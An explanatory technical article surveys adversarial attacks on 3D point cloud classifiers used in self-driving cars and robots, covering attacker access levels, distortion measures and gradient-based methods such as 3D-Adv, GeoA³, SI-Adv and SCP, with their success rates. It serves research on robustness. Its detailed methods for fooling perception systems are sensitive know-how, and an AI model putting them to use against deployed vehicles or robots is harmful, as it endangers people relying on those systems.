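# Black-box and white-box attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers

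## Point clouds, their classifiers and the levels of attacker access

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually taken from the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, which self-driving cars, drones and robots use to interpret their surroundings. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that assigns each cloud a label, such as "chair" or "airplane".

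Like image classifiers, these networks are open to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to the input that lead to a wrong label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) describes attacks that shift, add or drop points. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and how hard the attack is depends on what the attacker can find out about it. Attackers who can compute the victim's gradients (how fast its output changes as each coordinate changes) succeed almost every time. A cloud altered to fool one classifier often fails on another, as *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found for eight earlier attacks.

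### How a point cloud differs from an image

An image stores brightness and colour values in a fixed grid of pixels, so altering it changes the values at known locations. A point cloud has no grid, and in most classification experiments each point carries only its x, y and z coordinates. Altering those coordinates moves the points and may change which ones are neighbours.

The points also have no meaningful order, although a file has to list them in some sequence. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) state in *PointNet* that a network that takes N points must therefore give the same answer for all N! orderings. For 1,024 points, the usual number in these experiments, N! has more than 2,600 digits, so training on shuffled copies cannot cover them all.

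Real scans also sample objects unevenly, which *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) attributes to perspective, distance from the scanner and motion. One side of a chair may have hundreds of points and the other only a handful, so the fine detail a network has learned from dense regions may be missing from sparse ones.

### ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN

Most attack papers test on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually prepare each model as Qi and colleagues did in the PointNet paper, by sampling 1,024 points evenly over its surface and scaling them to fit a sphere of radius 1. These shapes are complete, free of noise and separated from any background.

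*Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, a dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 categories taken from scans of 700 indoor scenes. The objects have holes where the scanner's view was blocked, and some versions of the dataset include pieces of floor, wall or neighbouring furniture. In the hardest version, PB_T50_RS, the box used to cut each object out of its scene is shifted by up to half its size, rotated and rescaled. Uy and colleagues did this five times per object and discarded any cut-out that kept less than half of the object's points.

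Tang and colleagues describe ScanObjectNN as having 11,416 training and 2,882 test samples, about five times its 2,902 objects. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) gives the same counts for the PB_T50_RS variant, so the samples are repeated, differently cropped views of those objects.

Classifiers trained on clean shapes can perform poorly on scanned ones. Uy and colleagues trained six classifiers on ModelNet40 and tested them on the scans, using only the 11 shared categories and removing the background. None reached 50% accuracy. Attack results on ModelNet40 therefore apply to clean shapes, and attacks need to be tested separately on scans.

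### How the classifiers process a cloud

PointNet handles the lack of order in the simplest way. It applies one small network, h, to every point separately and then takes a maximum over the points:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( maxᵢ h(xᵢ) )

The network h turns the three coordinates of a point into 1,024 numbers, called features. For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value that any point produced, and another network, γ, turns the 1,024 maxima into one score per class. Because a maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, the label does not depend on the order of the points. Qi and colleagues compared this design with alternatives on ModelNet40. Accuracy was 45.0% for an ordinary network working on a sorted list of points, 78.5% for a recurrent network, 83.8% for averaging in place of the maximum, and 87.1% for the maximum. Adding two auxiliary networks, which align the cloud and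 its features before the maximum is taken, raised accuracy to 89.2%.

Each maximum comes from a single point, ties aside. The points that supply at least one maximum form the critical point set, and in the basic network, deleting all the others leaves the output unchanged. Qi and colleagues proved that this set has at most as many members as there are features. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, that bound allows every point to be critical, so the evidence for a small critical set is experimental. In their figures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton. Removing half of the points reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when the remaining points were well spread, and by 3.8 when the removal was random. Robustness to random loss is weak evidence of robustness against an adversary, who can target the critical points. The gradient is zero for all other points, so an attacker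 can't use it to decide which way to move them.

Because h works on one point at a time, PointNet does not directly represent local shapes such as edges or curves. PointNet++ captures them by running small PointNets on neighbourhoods. It first picks a spread-out subset of points by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from all earlier picks. It then gathers the points inside a ball around each pick, rewrites their coordinates relative to the centre, and condenses each ball into one feature vector with a small PointNet. The centres and their features form a smaller cloud, and the procedure repeats on it. To cope with uneven density, Qi and colleagues used balls of several sizes at once and randomly dropped up to 95% of the points in training. With both measures, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when they cut the test clouds from 1,024 points to 256.

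DGCNN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, works on links between points. It connects each point i to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes, for every neighbour j and every feature m,

eᵢⱼₘ = ReLU( θₘ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + φₘ · xᵢ )

where θ and φ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The difference xⱼ − xᵢ describes local shape, and xᵢ alone records where in the object the neighbourhood lies. A maximum over the neighbours gives the point's new features. The next layer then builds a new graph, choosing neighbours by closeness in feature space. Two legs of a table, far apart in the room, can become neighbours in a deep layer because their features resemble each other. Rebuilding the graph added about 0.7 points of accuracy. For an attacker it means that moving one point changes the features of the points around it and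 can rewire the later graphs as well.

*PCT* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Point Cloud Transformer, which adapts the attention mechanism of language models so that each point can use information from every other point. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each point's features. The dot product of one point's query with another's key sets a weight, and the normalised weights form a matrix A. Multiplying A by the values gives each point a weighted mixture of information from the whole cloud. Language models need an extra code for a word's position, but a point's coordinates already supply it. PCT makes two changes to the standard design. Each layer passes on the difference between a point's features and its attention mixture, instead of the mixture alone. Before any attention, two rounds of sampling and grouping reduce the cloud to 512 and then 256 points,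 each carrying a summary of its neighbourhood. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 91.0% for plain attention to 92.0% with the first change and 93.2% with both.

*PointMamba* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, imposes an order on the points. Its core, Mamba, is a state space model, which runs through a sequence step by step, updating a hidden state from the previous state and the new input. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the sequence length, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length, but the points must first be arranged in a sequence. PointMamba picks 64 key points by farthest point sampling and orders them along a Hilbert curve, which winds through space so that points close together on the curve are usually close in space. A transposed version of the curve gives a second ordering. A small PointNet turns each key point and its 32 nearest neighbours into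 one element of the sequence, and 12 Mamba blocks process the two orderings one after the other. On ScanObjectNN with background, accuracy was 92.6% with a random order and 94.3% with the full method.

The PointNet paper rejected sorting because, in general, no ordering of points in space stays stable when the points move slightly. PointMamba's Hilbert curve reduces this problem but does not remove it, since two close points can still lie far apart along the curve. PointNet has no such sequence, though whether attackers can exploit these jumps in PointMamba is a separate question.

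Liang and colleagues collected accuracies for these classifiers on both datasets, with PB_T50_RS as the ScanObjectNN version.

| Classifier | How it combines points | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | One maximum over all points | 89.2% | 68.0% |
| PointNet++ | Maxima inside nested balls | 90.7% | 77.9% |
| DGCNN | Maxima over nearest neighbours, with a new graph in each layer | 92.9% | 78.1% |
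| PCT | Attention among all sampled points | 93.2% | no figure |
| PointMamba | Two passes along a curve | 93.6% | 89.3% |

PointMamba's figures benefit from pre-training on an additional set of shapes, so they do not reflect its design alone. On ModelNet40, the oldest and newest classifiers differ by fewer than five percentage points in accuracy, even though they classify shapes in very different ways.

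### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's architecture and parameters. These are enough to compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to each point's coordinates, which shows the attacker which way to move each point. Naderi and Bajić also include the training data and training details in their definition, though gradient attacks generally don't need them.

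An attack is black-box if the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients. The score-based setting gives a black-box attacker the most information, because the attacker can submit a cloud to the victim model and receive its confidence for each class. If confidence in the current label drops from 0.92 to 0.90, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the last change helped. One early score-based attack in the survey, by Wicker and Kwiatkowska, picks points at random, tests removing each one, and keeps the removal if it makes a change of label more likely.

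A hard-label attacker can also submit clouds, but sees only the predicted class. The classifier still returns "chair" after nearly every small change to a correctly classified chair, so its answers are informative only near the boundary with another class.

In a transfer attack, the attacker usually makes the adversarial cloud without querying the victim. The attacker trains or downloads another classifier, the surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and applies the resulting cloud to the victim, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Tang and colleagues assume that the surrogate and victim share the same set of classes. In their experiments, as is common, the two models also share a training dataset, an advantage that an outsider might not have.

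A no-box attacker doesn't use a surrogate model either and works from shape data instead. For example, the attacker may find points that matter to the object's geometry and move or delete them.

These levels cannot be strictly ranked. A transfer attacker learns less about the victim than a hard-label attacker does, but has a complete model of a similar kind. Papers also define the levels differently. Naderi and Bajić define a black-box attacker as one with access to the model's input and output, but they also count a "model-free" attack that uses neither as black-box. Tang and colleagues use "black-box" for transfer without queries. An attack by Huang and colleagues, which the survey lists as black-box, combines queries to the victim with information from a surrogate. A grey-box category covers partial knowledge, but the survey says the boundaries "are not crisp", partly because an attacker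 with full access may use only some of it. Two "black-box success rates" can therefore describe attackers with quite different capabilities, so it is safer to check what each attacker queried and which gradients it computed.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most attacks that shift points solve some version of one problem. Write the cloud as P, a table of n rows and three columns, and its true label as y. The attacker looks for a table of displacements δ that minimises

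L_mis(f, P + δ, y) + λ · L_per(P, P + δ), subject to D(P, P + δ) ≤ ε

The misclassification loss L_mis falls as the output of the classifier f moves away from the correct answer. A common choice is the negative of the training loss, so the attack raises the loss that training lowered. The distortion penalty L_per grows as the altered cloud departs from the original, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The last condition is a hard limit that keeps the change D within the perturbation budget ε, regardless of the values of the two terms. The classifier f is the victim in a white-box attack and the surrogate in a transfer attack, which counts as a success only if the victim also errs.

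Tang and colleagues, for example, use a penalty equal to the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance, with λ = 1, and a budget that caps the largest change at 0.18 or 0.45. In a cloud scaled to a sphere of radius 1, a cap of 0.18 on each coordinate lets a point move by 9% of the object's full width along every axis, and a cap of 0.45 lets it move by more than a fifth. The penalty usually keeps the typical point well below these limits, but a budget of 0.45 does not guarantee that the changes will go unnoticed.

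An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, so its L_mis rewards confidence in that class. Naderi and Bajić distinguish attacks that aim for the most likely wrong label from attacks that aim for a random one. Getting a motorcycle misclassified as a bicycle is presumably easier than getting it misclassified as a bathtub. The attack success rate is the share of clouds on which the attack achieves its goal, so targeted and untargeted rates are not comparable.

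### Measuring the change

If the attacker only shifts points, each altered point has a known original, and one can simply measure how far it went. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest shift, and the ℓ₂ norm takes the square root of the summed squares. If the attacker adds or drops points, the pairing is gone. Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid the need for it by matching each point to the nearest point of the other cloud. For an original cloud P and an altered cloud Q, common forms are

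Chamfer(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σₚ min_q ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_q minₚ ‖q − p‖²

Hausdorff(P, Q) = max { maxₚ min_q ‖p − q‖ , max_q minₚ ‖q − p‖ }

Suppose a cloud has three points, a = (0, 0, 0), b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 2, 0), and an attacker moves c to (0, 0.5, 0). Points a and b stay in place, so they contribute zero in both directions. The nearest point to the original c in the altered cloud is the moved c, 1.5 away. The nearest point to the moved c in the original cloud is a, 0.5 away. The Chamfer distance is 2.25/3 + 0.25/3, or about 0.83, and the Hausdorff distance is 1.5.

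These distances also depend on the definition used. Some authors sum where others average, which would make the Chamfer distance in this example 2.5. Some use a squared or one-sided Hausdorff distance. Naderi and Bajić print a formula that is both squared and one-sided. It measures from the original points, but their explanation of it measures from the altered ones. For the three points above, the formula gives 2.25 and the explanation gives 0.25. Distortion figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

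Both distances ignore the order of the points, which is appropriate for an unordered set. If b and c swapped places, both distances would be zero even though the points had moved, because the set would be the same.

### The graph Fourier transform

The graph Fourier transform separates changes that roughen a surface from changes that gently bend the whole object, which neither distance does. It writes the cloud as a sum of smooth and rough patterns, much as the ordinary Fourier transform splits a sound into low and high tones.

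The construction begins with a graph that links each point to its K nearest neighbours. *PWAVEP* (2026), a defence that filters suspect clouds, uses K = 20 and gives all links equal weight. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D holds the number of links at each point. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. For any list h of one number per point, hᵀLh is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the values at the two linked points, so it is small when neighbours have similar values.

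The next step is to find the eigenvectors of L, the patterns that L only rescales. In the notation of *Graph Signal Processing for Geometric Data and Beyond* (2020), L = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ holds their eigenvalues in increasing order from λ₁ = 0. Each eigenvalue is the roughness of its pattern, so it acts as a frequency. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) shows that patterns with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, while those with larger eigenvalues cross zero more often.

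The last step is to put the x-coordinates of all points in a vector x and compute x̂ = Uᵀx, then do the same for y and z. The entries of x̂ are the coefficients, one per frequency. Multiplying the coefficients by U restores the coordinates exactly.

The three original points from the distance example illustrate this. With K = 1, b and c each link to a, so the points form the chain b–a–c. The Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, with patterns proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The y-coordinates along the chain are 0, 0, 2, and their coefficients, up to sign, are 1.15, 1.41 and 0.82. Setting the last coefficient to zero and transforming back gives −1/3, 2/3, 5/3. The y-coordinates now rise evenly instead of jumping at the last point, and their average is unchanged.

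On a real object, the low frequencies carry the overall shape and the high ones carry fine detail. *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (2022) illustrates this by removing or disturbing the bands one at a time on an airplane. An attacker can also change the frequencies directly. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) alters the coefficients with a learned filter and then inverts the transform to obtain the adversarial cloud. The frequency patterns of a point cloud depend on the graph built from its points, whereas all images of a given size share the same patterns. A defender who receives only the altered cloud, as in *PWAVEP*, therefore has to build the graph from points that the attacker has already moved.

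## How attacks use full gradient access

A white-box attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used to adjust a network's weights during training. One backward pass gives each point a vector. Moving the point in the vector's direction raises the loss fastest, and the vector's length is the rate of increase. Attacks differ in how they use these vectors to move the points.

### Stepping along the gradient

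The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), originally an attack on image classifiers, takes a single step:

P′ = P + ε · sign( ∇J(f(P), y) )

Here J is the training loss. The sign function replaces every positive entry of the gradient with 1 and every negative entry with −1, so each coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε. In a targeted attack, y is the class the attacker chose, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

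Taking the sign of the gradient lets each point move in only a few directions, mostly the eight diagonals. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) therefore tries two other ways of scaling the step. Dividing each point's gradient by its own length moves every point the same distance, in any direction. Dividing all the gradients by their overall length moves points with large gradients far while the rest barely move, which can create outliers visibly off the surface.

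A gradient is only accurate close to the current cloud, so the iterative version (I-FGM) takes several steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. With whole-cloud scaling on ModelNet40, one step fooled PointNet on 58.8% of the clouds it had classified correctly, and ten steps fooled it on 90.1%. The rates for PointNet++ were 36.5% and 96.4%. On an easier 16-class subset, the iterative attack also changed the clouds less, with an average ℓ₂ distance from the original of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the single step. An ℓ₂ distance of 1.0, spread evenly over 1,024 points, is about 0.03 per point.

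Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a correction after every step:

Pₜ₊₁ = Π( Pₜ + α · sign(∇J) )

The projection Π returns the cloud to the perturbation budget. If the budget caps how far each coordinate can move, Π is clipping. With a cap of 0.05, a coordinate that started at 0.30 must stay between 0.25 and 0.35. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) used caps from 0.01 to 0.075 and set α to a tenth of the cap, so a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit in ten steps.

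*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) argues that most gradient attacks distort some regions more than necessary because they apply the same step size to every point and every cloud.

### Which points receive a gradient

Suppose a toy classifier computes one feature per point, h(x, y, z) = 2x + y, takes the maximum F over all points, and outputs "chair" if F is above 1.6. The attacker tries to lower F in signed steps of 0.1. The table lists h for each point.

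| Point | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = (1, 0, 0) | **2.0** | 1.7 | **1.7** | 1.4 |
| c = (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| d = (0.7, 0.4, 0) | 1.8 | **1.8** | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Label | chair | chair | chair | not chair |

At the start, b supplies the maximum, so the gradient of F is (2, 1, 0) at b and zero at the other three points, where a small move leaves F at 2.0. Step 1 moves b to (0.9, −0.1, 0). Now d supplies the maximum, so the second gradient is nonzero only at d, and step 2 moves that point. Step 3 moves b again, and F drops to 1.5. A single step of any size could not have worked, because d would have kept F at 1.8. If the classifier averaged the four values instead, the gradient would be (0.5, 0.25, 0) at all four points at once.

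PointNet takes 1,024 maxima. Leaving aside its alignment networks, the gradient at a point p is

∇ₚJ = Σₖ (∂J/∂Fₖ) · ∇hₖ(p)

where the sum runs only over the features k for which p supplies the maximum. One backward pass therefore tells the white-box attacker which points to move and in which direction.

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Less Is More* that, on ModelNet40, I-FGM moved 670 of 1,024 points when attacking PointNet and all 1,024 when attacking DGCNN. In DGCNN, the gradient also reaches a point through its neighbours' features.

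Points without a gradient at the start may gain one later, as d did. This may explain why the attack in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), which tries to move as few points as possible, also selected points that were not critical points of PointNet. About half of the selected points were critical, and about 80% were critical or close to a critical point.

Since one point can supply many maxima, moving a single point may be enough. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) reached 98.7% success on PointNet this way, though the point ended up far from the object, with an average Hausdorff distance of 0.86. Replacing the maximum with a median reduced success to 0.9%. A single point can shift a median only as far as the next value, but it can raise a maximum without limit.

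### Trading misclassification against distortion

Gradient steps work within a budget that the attacker sets in advance. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, searched instead for the smallest change that succeeds. Their attack, 3D-Adv, adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack on images and minimises

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(P′) − Zₜ(P′), 0 ) + λ · D(P, P′)

where Zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, t is the target class and D is the ℓ₂ distance. As long as another class leads, the first term pushes the cloud towards t. Once t takes the lead, that term and its gradient are zero, so only the distance term acts, and it draws the points back towards their original positions until t is about to lose its lead. The final cloud tends to lie just past the boundary between classes.

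If λ is too large, the points hardly move and the attack fails, but if it is too small, the attack succeeds and the change is obvious. Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step binary search for λ on each cloud and kept the smallest successful change.

They took 25 test objects from each of ten classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each one as each of the other nine. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The average ℓ₂ change was 0.30, about 0.01 per point if spread evenly, and ranged from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. The targeted version of Liu and colleagues' iterative attack had averaged a 79.6% success rate on their 16 classes.

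Xiang and colleagues also attacked by adding points while leaving the original ones unchanged. They placed the new points on top of critical points, then used the optimiser to shift the added points. This attack succeeded every time, with an average of 88 added points when D was the Hausdorff distance and 51 when it was the Chamfer distance. Packing the added points into three small clusters gave 99.3% success, and a single cluster gave 78.8%.

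### Keeping the surface smooth

Because success rates are already this high, later work on attacks has mainly tried to hide the change better. Wen, Lin and colleagues argued in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) that point clouds are harder to alter unnoticed than photographs. Texture and shading hide faint noise in a photograph. A point cloud has neither, so people judge its shape from depth and outline, and a few stray points make the outline look spiky.

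Their attack, GeoA³, adds a penalty for changes in local curvature. For a point p with 16 nearest neighbours q, it computes

κ(p) = (1/16) Σ_q | ⟨ (q − p)/‖q − p‖ , nₚ ⟩ |

where nₚ is the unit normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. GeoA³ estimates the normal as the direction in which the neighbourhood spreads least. On a flat patch, every neighbour lies at right angles to the normal, so κ is zero. If the attacker lifts p off the patch by as much as the distance to its neighbours, the lines to them tilt by 45 degrees and κ rises to 0.71. The curvature term is the average squared difference between κ at each altered point and κ at the nearest original point. A corner can therefore stay sharp at no cost, while a spike on a flat panel is expensive.

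GeoA³'s full penalty is the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance plus a curvature term. It also replaces 3D-Adv's loss with one that keeps rewarding confidence in the target class after the attack has succeeded.

Every version of GeoA³ that Wen and colleagues tested reached a 100% success rate on PointNet, so they compared roughness instead. Their measure takes the worst point in the cloud and averages its neighbours' distances from the local tangent plane. Roughness was 0.177 for 3D-Adv and 0.097 for GeoA³. It rose to 0.106 when they removed the curvature term from GeoA³, and to 0.159 when they removed the Hausdorff term. The Hausdorff term therefore reduced roughness more than the curvature term did, although the measure favours it because both are based on the worst point. Both terms also make the change harder to remove with outlier filters.

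Wen and colleagues then showed 128 people an original cloud beside two altered ones. In 82% of 1,500 trials, the participants judged GeoA³'s version closer to the original than 3D-Adv's. They had to choose one of the two, so the study shows that GeoA³'s changes are less noticeable than 3D-Adv's, but people may still notice them. *PWAVEP* summarises a later attack, HiT-ADV, which hides its deformations in regions that are already complex and sharply curved.

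### Moving points within the surface

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents SI-Adv, an attack that restricts the direction in which points move instead of penalising the results of the movement. Each point can move only within its tangent plane, the plane that touches the surface at that point.

SI-Adv estimates the normal n at each point from its neighbours, as GeoA³ does. It then switches to coordinates with two axes in the tangent plane and the third along the normal, computes the gradient g, and discards the third component. In the original coordinates, this leaves

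g_tan = g − (g · n) n

For a horizontal patch with n = (0, 0, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), the attacker keeps (0.3, 0.4, 0). The length drops from 1.3 to 0.5, so a small step has less than 40% of the effect of an equally long step along the full gradient, but the point stays close to the surface. After each step, SI-Adv converts back to ordinary coordinates, clips the change and estimates the planes again. Converting to local coordinates requires subtracting (p · n)n from each point p before rotating, but the published formula adds it, which would not bring the third coordinate to zero.

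The length of g_tan also ranks the points by sensitivity, which Huang and colleagues use in a separate query attack.

They compared untargeted attacks on ModelNet40 under a cap of 0.16 per coordinate, with SI-Adv taking 50 steps of size 0.007.

| Victim | Attack | Success | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | I-FGM | 100.0% | 6.96 | 3.04 | 1.17 |
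| PointNet | 3D-Adv | 99.9% | 3.25 | 2.11 | 4.94 |
| PointNet | SI-Adv | 99.8% | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.32 |
| DGCNN | I-FGM | 99.5% | 16.85 | 2.39 | 2.02 |
| DGCNN | 3D-Adv | 100.0% | 10.12 | 2.46 | 18.73 |
| DGCNN | SI-Adv | 99.9% | 6.33 | 1.27 | 3.87 |

On PointNet, SI-Adv succeeded on 99.8% of clouds with a Chamfer distance of 2.15 × 10⁻⁴, a third below 3D-Adv's 3.25 × 10⁻⁴. The Hausdorff distances were almost equal, so SI-Adv reduced how far points typically moved but barely changed the largest shift. On DGCNN, it also halved the Hausdorff distance. SI-Adv was about four to five times faster than 3D-Adv, which must repeat its optimisation for each value of λ.

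The tangent plane approximates the surface well only where the surface is nearly flat. Moving a point 0.1 along the tangent of a ball with radius 0.5 leaves it 0.01 off the surface, while the same move across a rod of radius 0.05 leaves it 0.06 off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness at edges and corners, where the estimated normals are also less reliable, and suggest taking more, smaller steps.

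Sliding a point along the surface changes how the cloud samples the object but not the object's shape. Liu and colleagues had tested a strict version of this, in which each point had to stay inside the CAD-model triangle it came from. This attack fooled PointNet on only 26.0% of clouds. It took fewer steps than SI-Adv and confined points much more tightly, so the two results do not conflict.

Wen and colleagues objected that an attack of this kind would fail if someone sampled the same surface again. They built a variant of GeoA³ that does the opposite of SI-Adv, moving points only along the normal so that the surface itself bulges or shrinks. They then reconstructed a surface from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it. The attack still worked on 19.7% of clouds for PointNet, 11.2% for PointNet++ and 8.2% for DGCNN. Most of the effect therefore depended on the exact positions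 of the points, even in an attack designed to change the shape.

### Moving fewer points

*Less Is More*, by Tang, Hao and colleagues, introduced SCP, an attack that hides its changes by leaving most of the cloud untouched. SCP takes the 256 points with the largest gradients as candidates and builds a set from them, adding a candidate if the misclassification loss remains convex, or bowl-shaped, when all the points in the set can move together.

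The test uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Let A be the block for the points already in the set, C the candidate's own 3 × 3 block, and B the block of cross terms between the two. The candidate passes if the smallest eigenvalue of

C − BᵀA⁻¹B

is positive, with a tolerance of one millionth. An optimiser like that of 3D-Adv then moves the chosen points.

SCP reached 100% success against four classifiers on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. The table compares it with SI-Adv on ModelNet40. Both attacks were tuned for maximum success, so SI-Adv's distortions are higher than in Huang and colleagues' own test.

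| Victim | SCP: points moved | SCP: Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | SCP: Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | SI-Adv: points moved | SI-Adv: Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | SI-Adv: Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 998 | 2.86 | 2.26 |
| DGCNN | 62 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1,024 | 8.91 | 1.81 |
| Point Transformer | 52 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1,024 | 13.46 | 3.04 |
| Mamba3D | 49 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1,024 | 5.69 | 1.72 |

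On ScanObjectNN, SCP moved between 32 and 60 points, with Chamfer distances from 0.42 to 1.68 × 10⁻⁴. Moving only two points fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 clouds, and moving five fooled it on 98.0%, but the Hausdorff distance was higher with so few points.

The Chamfer distance makes a sparse attack's changes look small, because it averages over all the points, including those that never moved. On PointNet, SCP's total ℓ₂ change was 0.52, or roughly 0.09 for each of the 34 points it moved, while SI-Adv's was 0.78, or about 0.025 for each of its 998. On DGCNN, SCP's total was slightly higher, at 1.38 against SI-Adv's 1.35.

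*Less Is More* attributes the attack's success to cooperation, meaning that the chosen points achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The mathematics does not establish this. For a convex loss, the loss at an average of several displacements is lower than the average of their losses, but the paper defines cooperation by the opposite inequality. The term BᵀA⁻¹B can also only lower the eigenvalues, so strong interaction of any kind makes a candidate more likely to fail the convexity test. In the experiments, SCP's step-by-step selection performs almost identically to a slower version that computes the whole Hessian. No experiment picks points by gradient size alone, so it is unclear how much the convexity test contributes.

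### Changing the topology

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) proposed attacking a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, which survive bending and stretching. It measures these features with persistent homology, in which a ball grows around every point. As the balls meet, separate pieces merge, and loops and voids form and later fill in. For example, four points at the corners of a square with side 1 form a loop when the balls reach a radius of 0.5. The loop fills in at 0.71, so its lifetime is 0.21. Long lifetimes usually indicate real holes, while short ones usually result from how the points happened to be sampled.

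These radii depend on the positions of the points, so an attacker can compute their gradients. Topo-ADV minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The misclassification loss (weight 10) is similar to that of 3D-Adv but untargeted. The geometric loss (weight 5) covers Chamfer distance, normals, curvature and smoothness. The topological loss (weight 0.001) first shortens the longest lifetimes, then lengthens them. After each step, Topo-ADV removes the movement along the normal, as SI-Adv does, and limits each point's total displacement to 0.55.

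On ModelNet40, Topo-ADV succeeded on 99.86% of clouds for PointNet and 100% for DGCNN, and on ScanObjectNN it reached 100% for both. Nampoothiry and colleagues do not count the points moved, and the method does not limit their number. On ModelNet40 they report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024, a Hausdorff distance of 0.23 and an ℓ₂ distance of 0.54. Their Chamfer distance uses unsquared distances, so it is not comparable with the one defined earlier. In a cloud of radius 1, a Hausdorff distance of 0.23 means the worst point is almost a quarter of the radius away from the original cloud, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the clouds as "geometrically indistinguishable". The points stayed very evenly spaced, but on DGCNN Topo-ADV changed the spread of curvature more than did nine of the ten attacks it was compared with.

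The topological loss has little effect on the success rate. Against PointNet, the attack succeeded on 99.19% of clouds with the misclassification loss alone and 99.09% with the topological loss added. As published, one part of the topological loss works against its purpose, because minimising the squared difference between the topological summaries of the altered and original clouds makes those summaries more alike. The topology of the altered clouds did change, mainly in their enclosed voids, but Nampoothiry and colleagues did not measure this for other attacks, which may change the voids just as much.

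## How large the gap is, by each measure

The gap between white-box and black-box attacks depends on what the comparison holds fixed. It is nearly as large as it could be when the perturbation budget is fixed and the attacker can't query the victim model. Tang and colleagues, who introduced the transfer attack CoSA in January 2026, also tested older attacks on ModelNet40, limiting the change in each coordinate to 0.18. The clouds that 3D-Adv computed on PointNet fooled PointNet every time, but only 1.4% of them fooled DGCNN. An attacker who can query the victim model may reach 100% success without gradients. The two kinds of attack then differ in how many queries they need and how much they have to change the cloud.

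### Success at a fixed budget

The table gives the rates that Tang and colleagues report for two white-box attacks computed on PointNet. The KNN attack resembles 3D-Adv but also penalises points that lie far from their nearest neighbours, which keeps the surface smoother.

| Attack | Dataset | PointNet (white-box) | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | ModelNet40 | 100.0% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
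| KNN | ModelNet40 | 99.7% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| 3D-Adv | ScanObjectNN | 100.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| KNN | ScanObjectNN | 100.0% | 49.3% | 54.4% | 45.2% |

3D-Adv transfers badly from other surrogates too. Over all twelve pairs of different models on ModelNet40, its success rate averaged 3.0%, with a high of 7.5% from DGCNN to PointMamba. KNN's rate varied far more, from 5.6% (PointNet to PointMamba) to 45.7% (PCT to PointMamba), so an attack's success rate with one surrogate is a poor guide to its rate with another.

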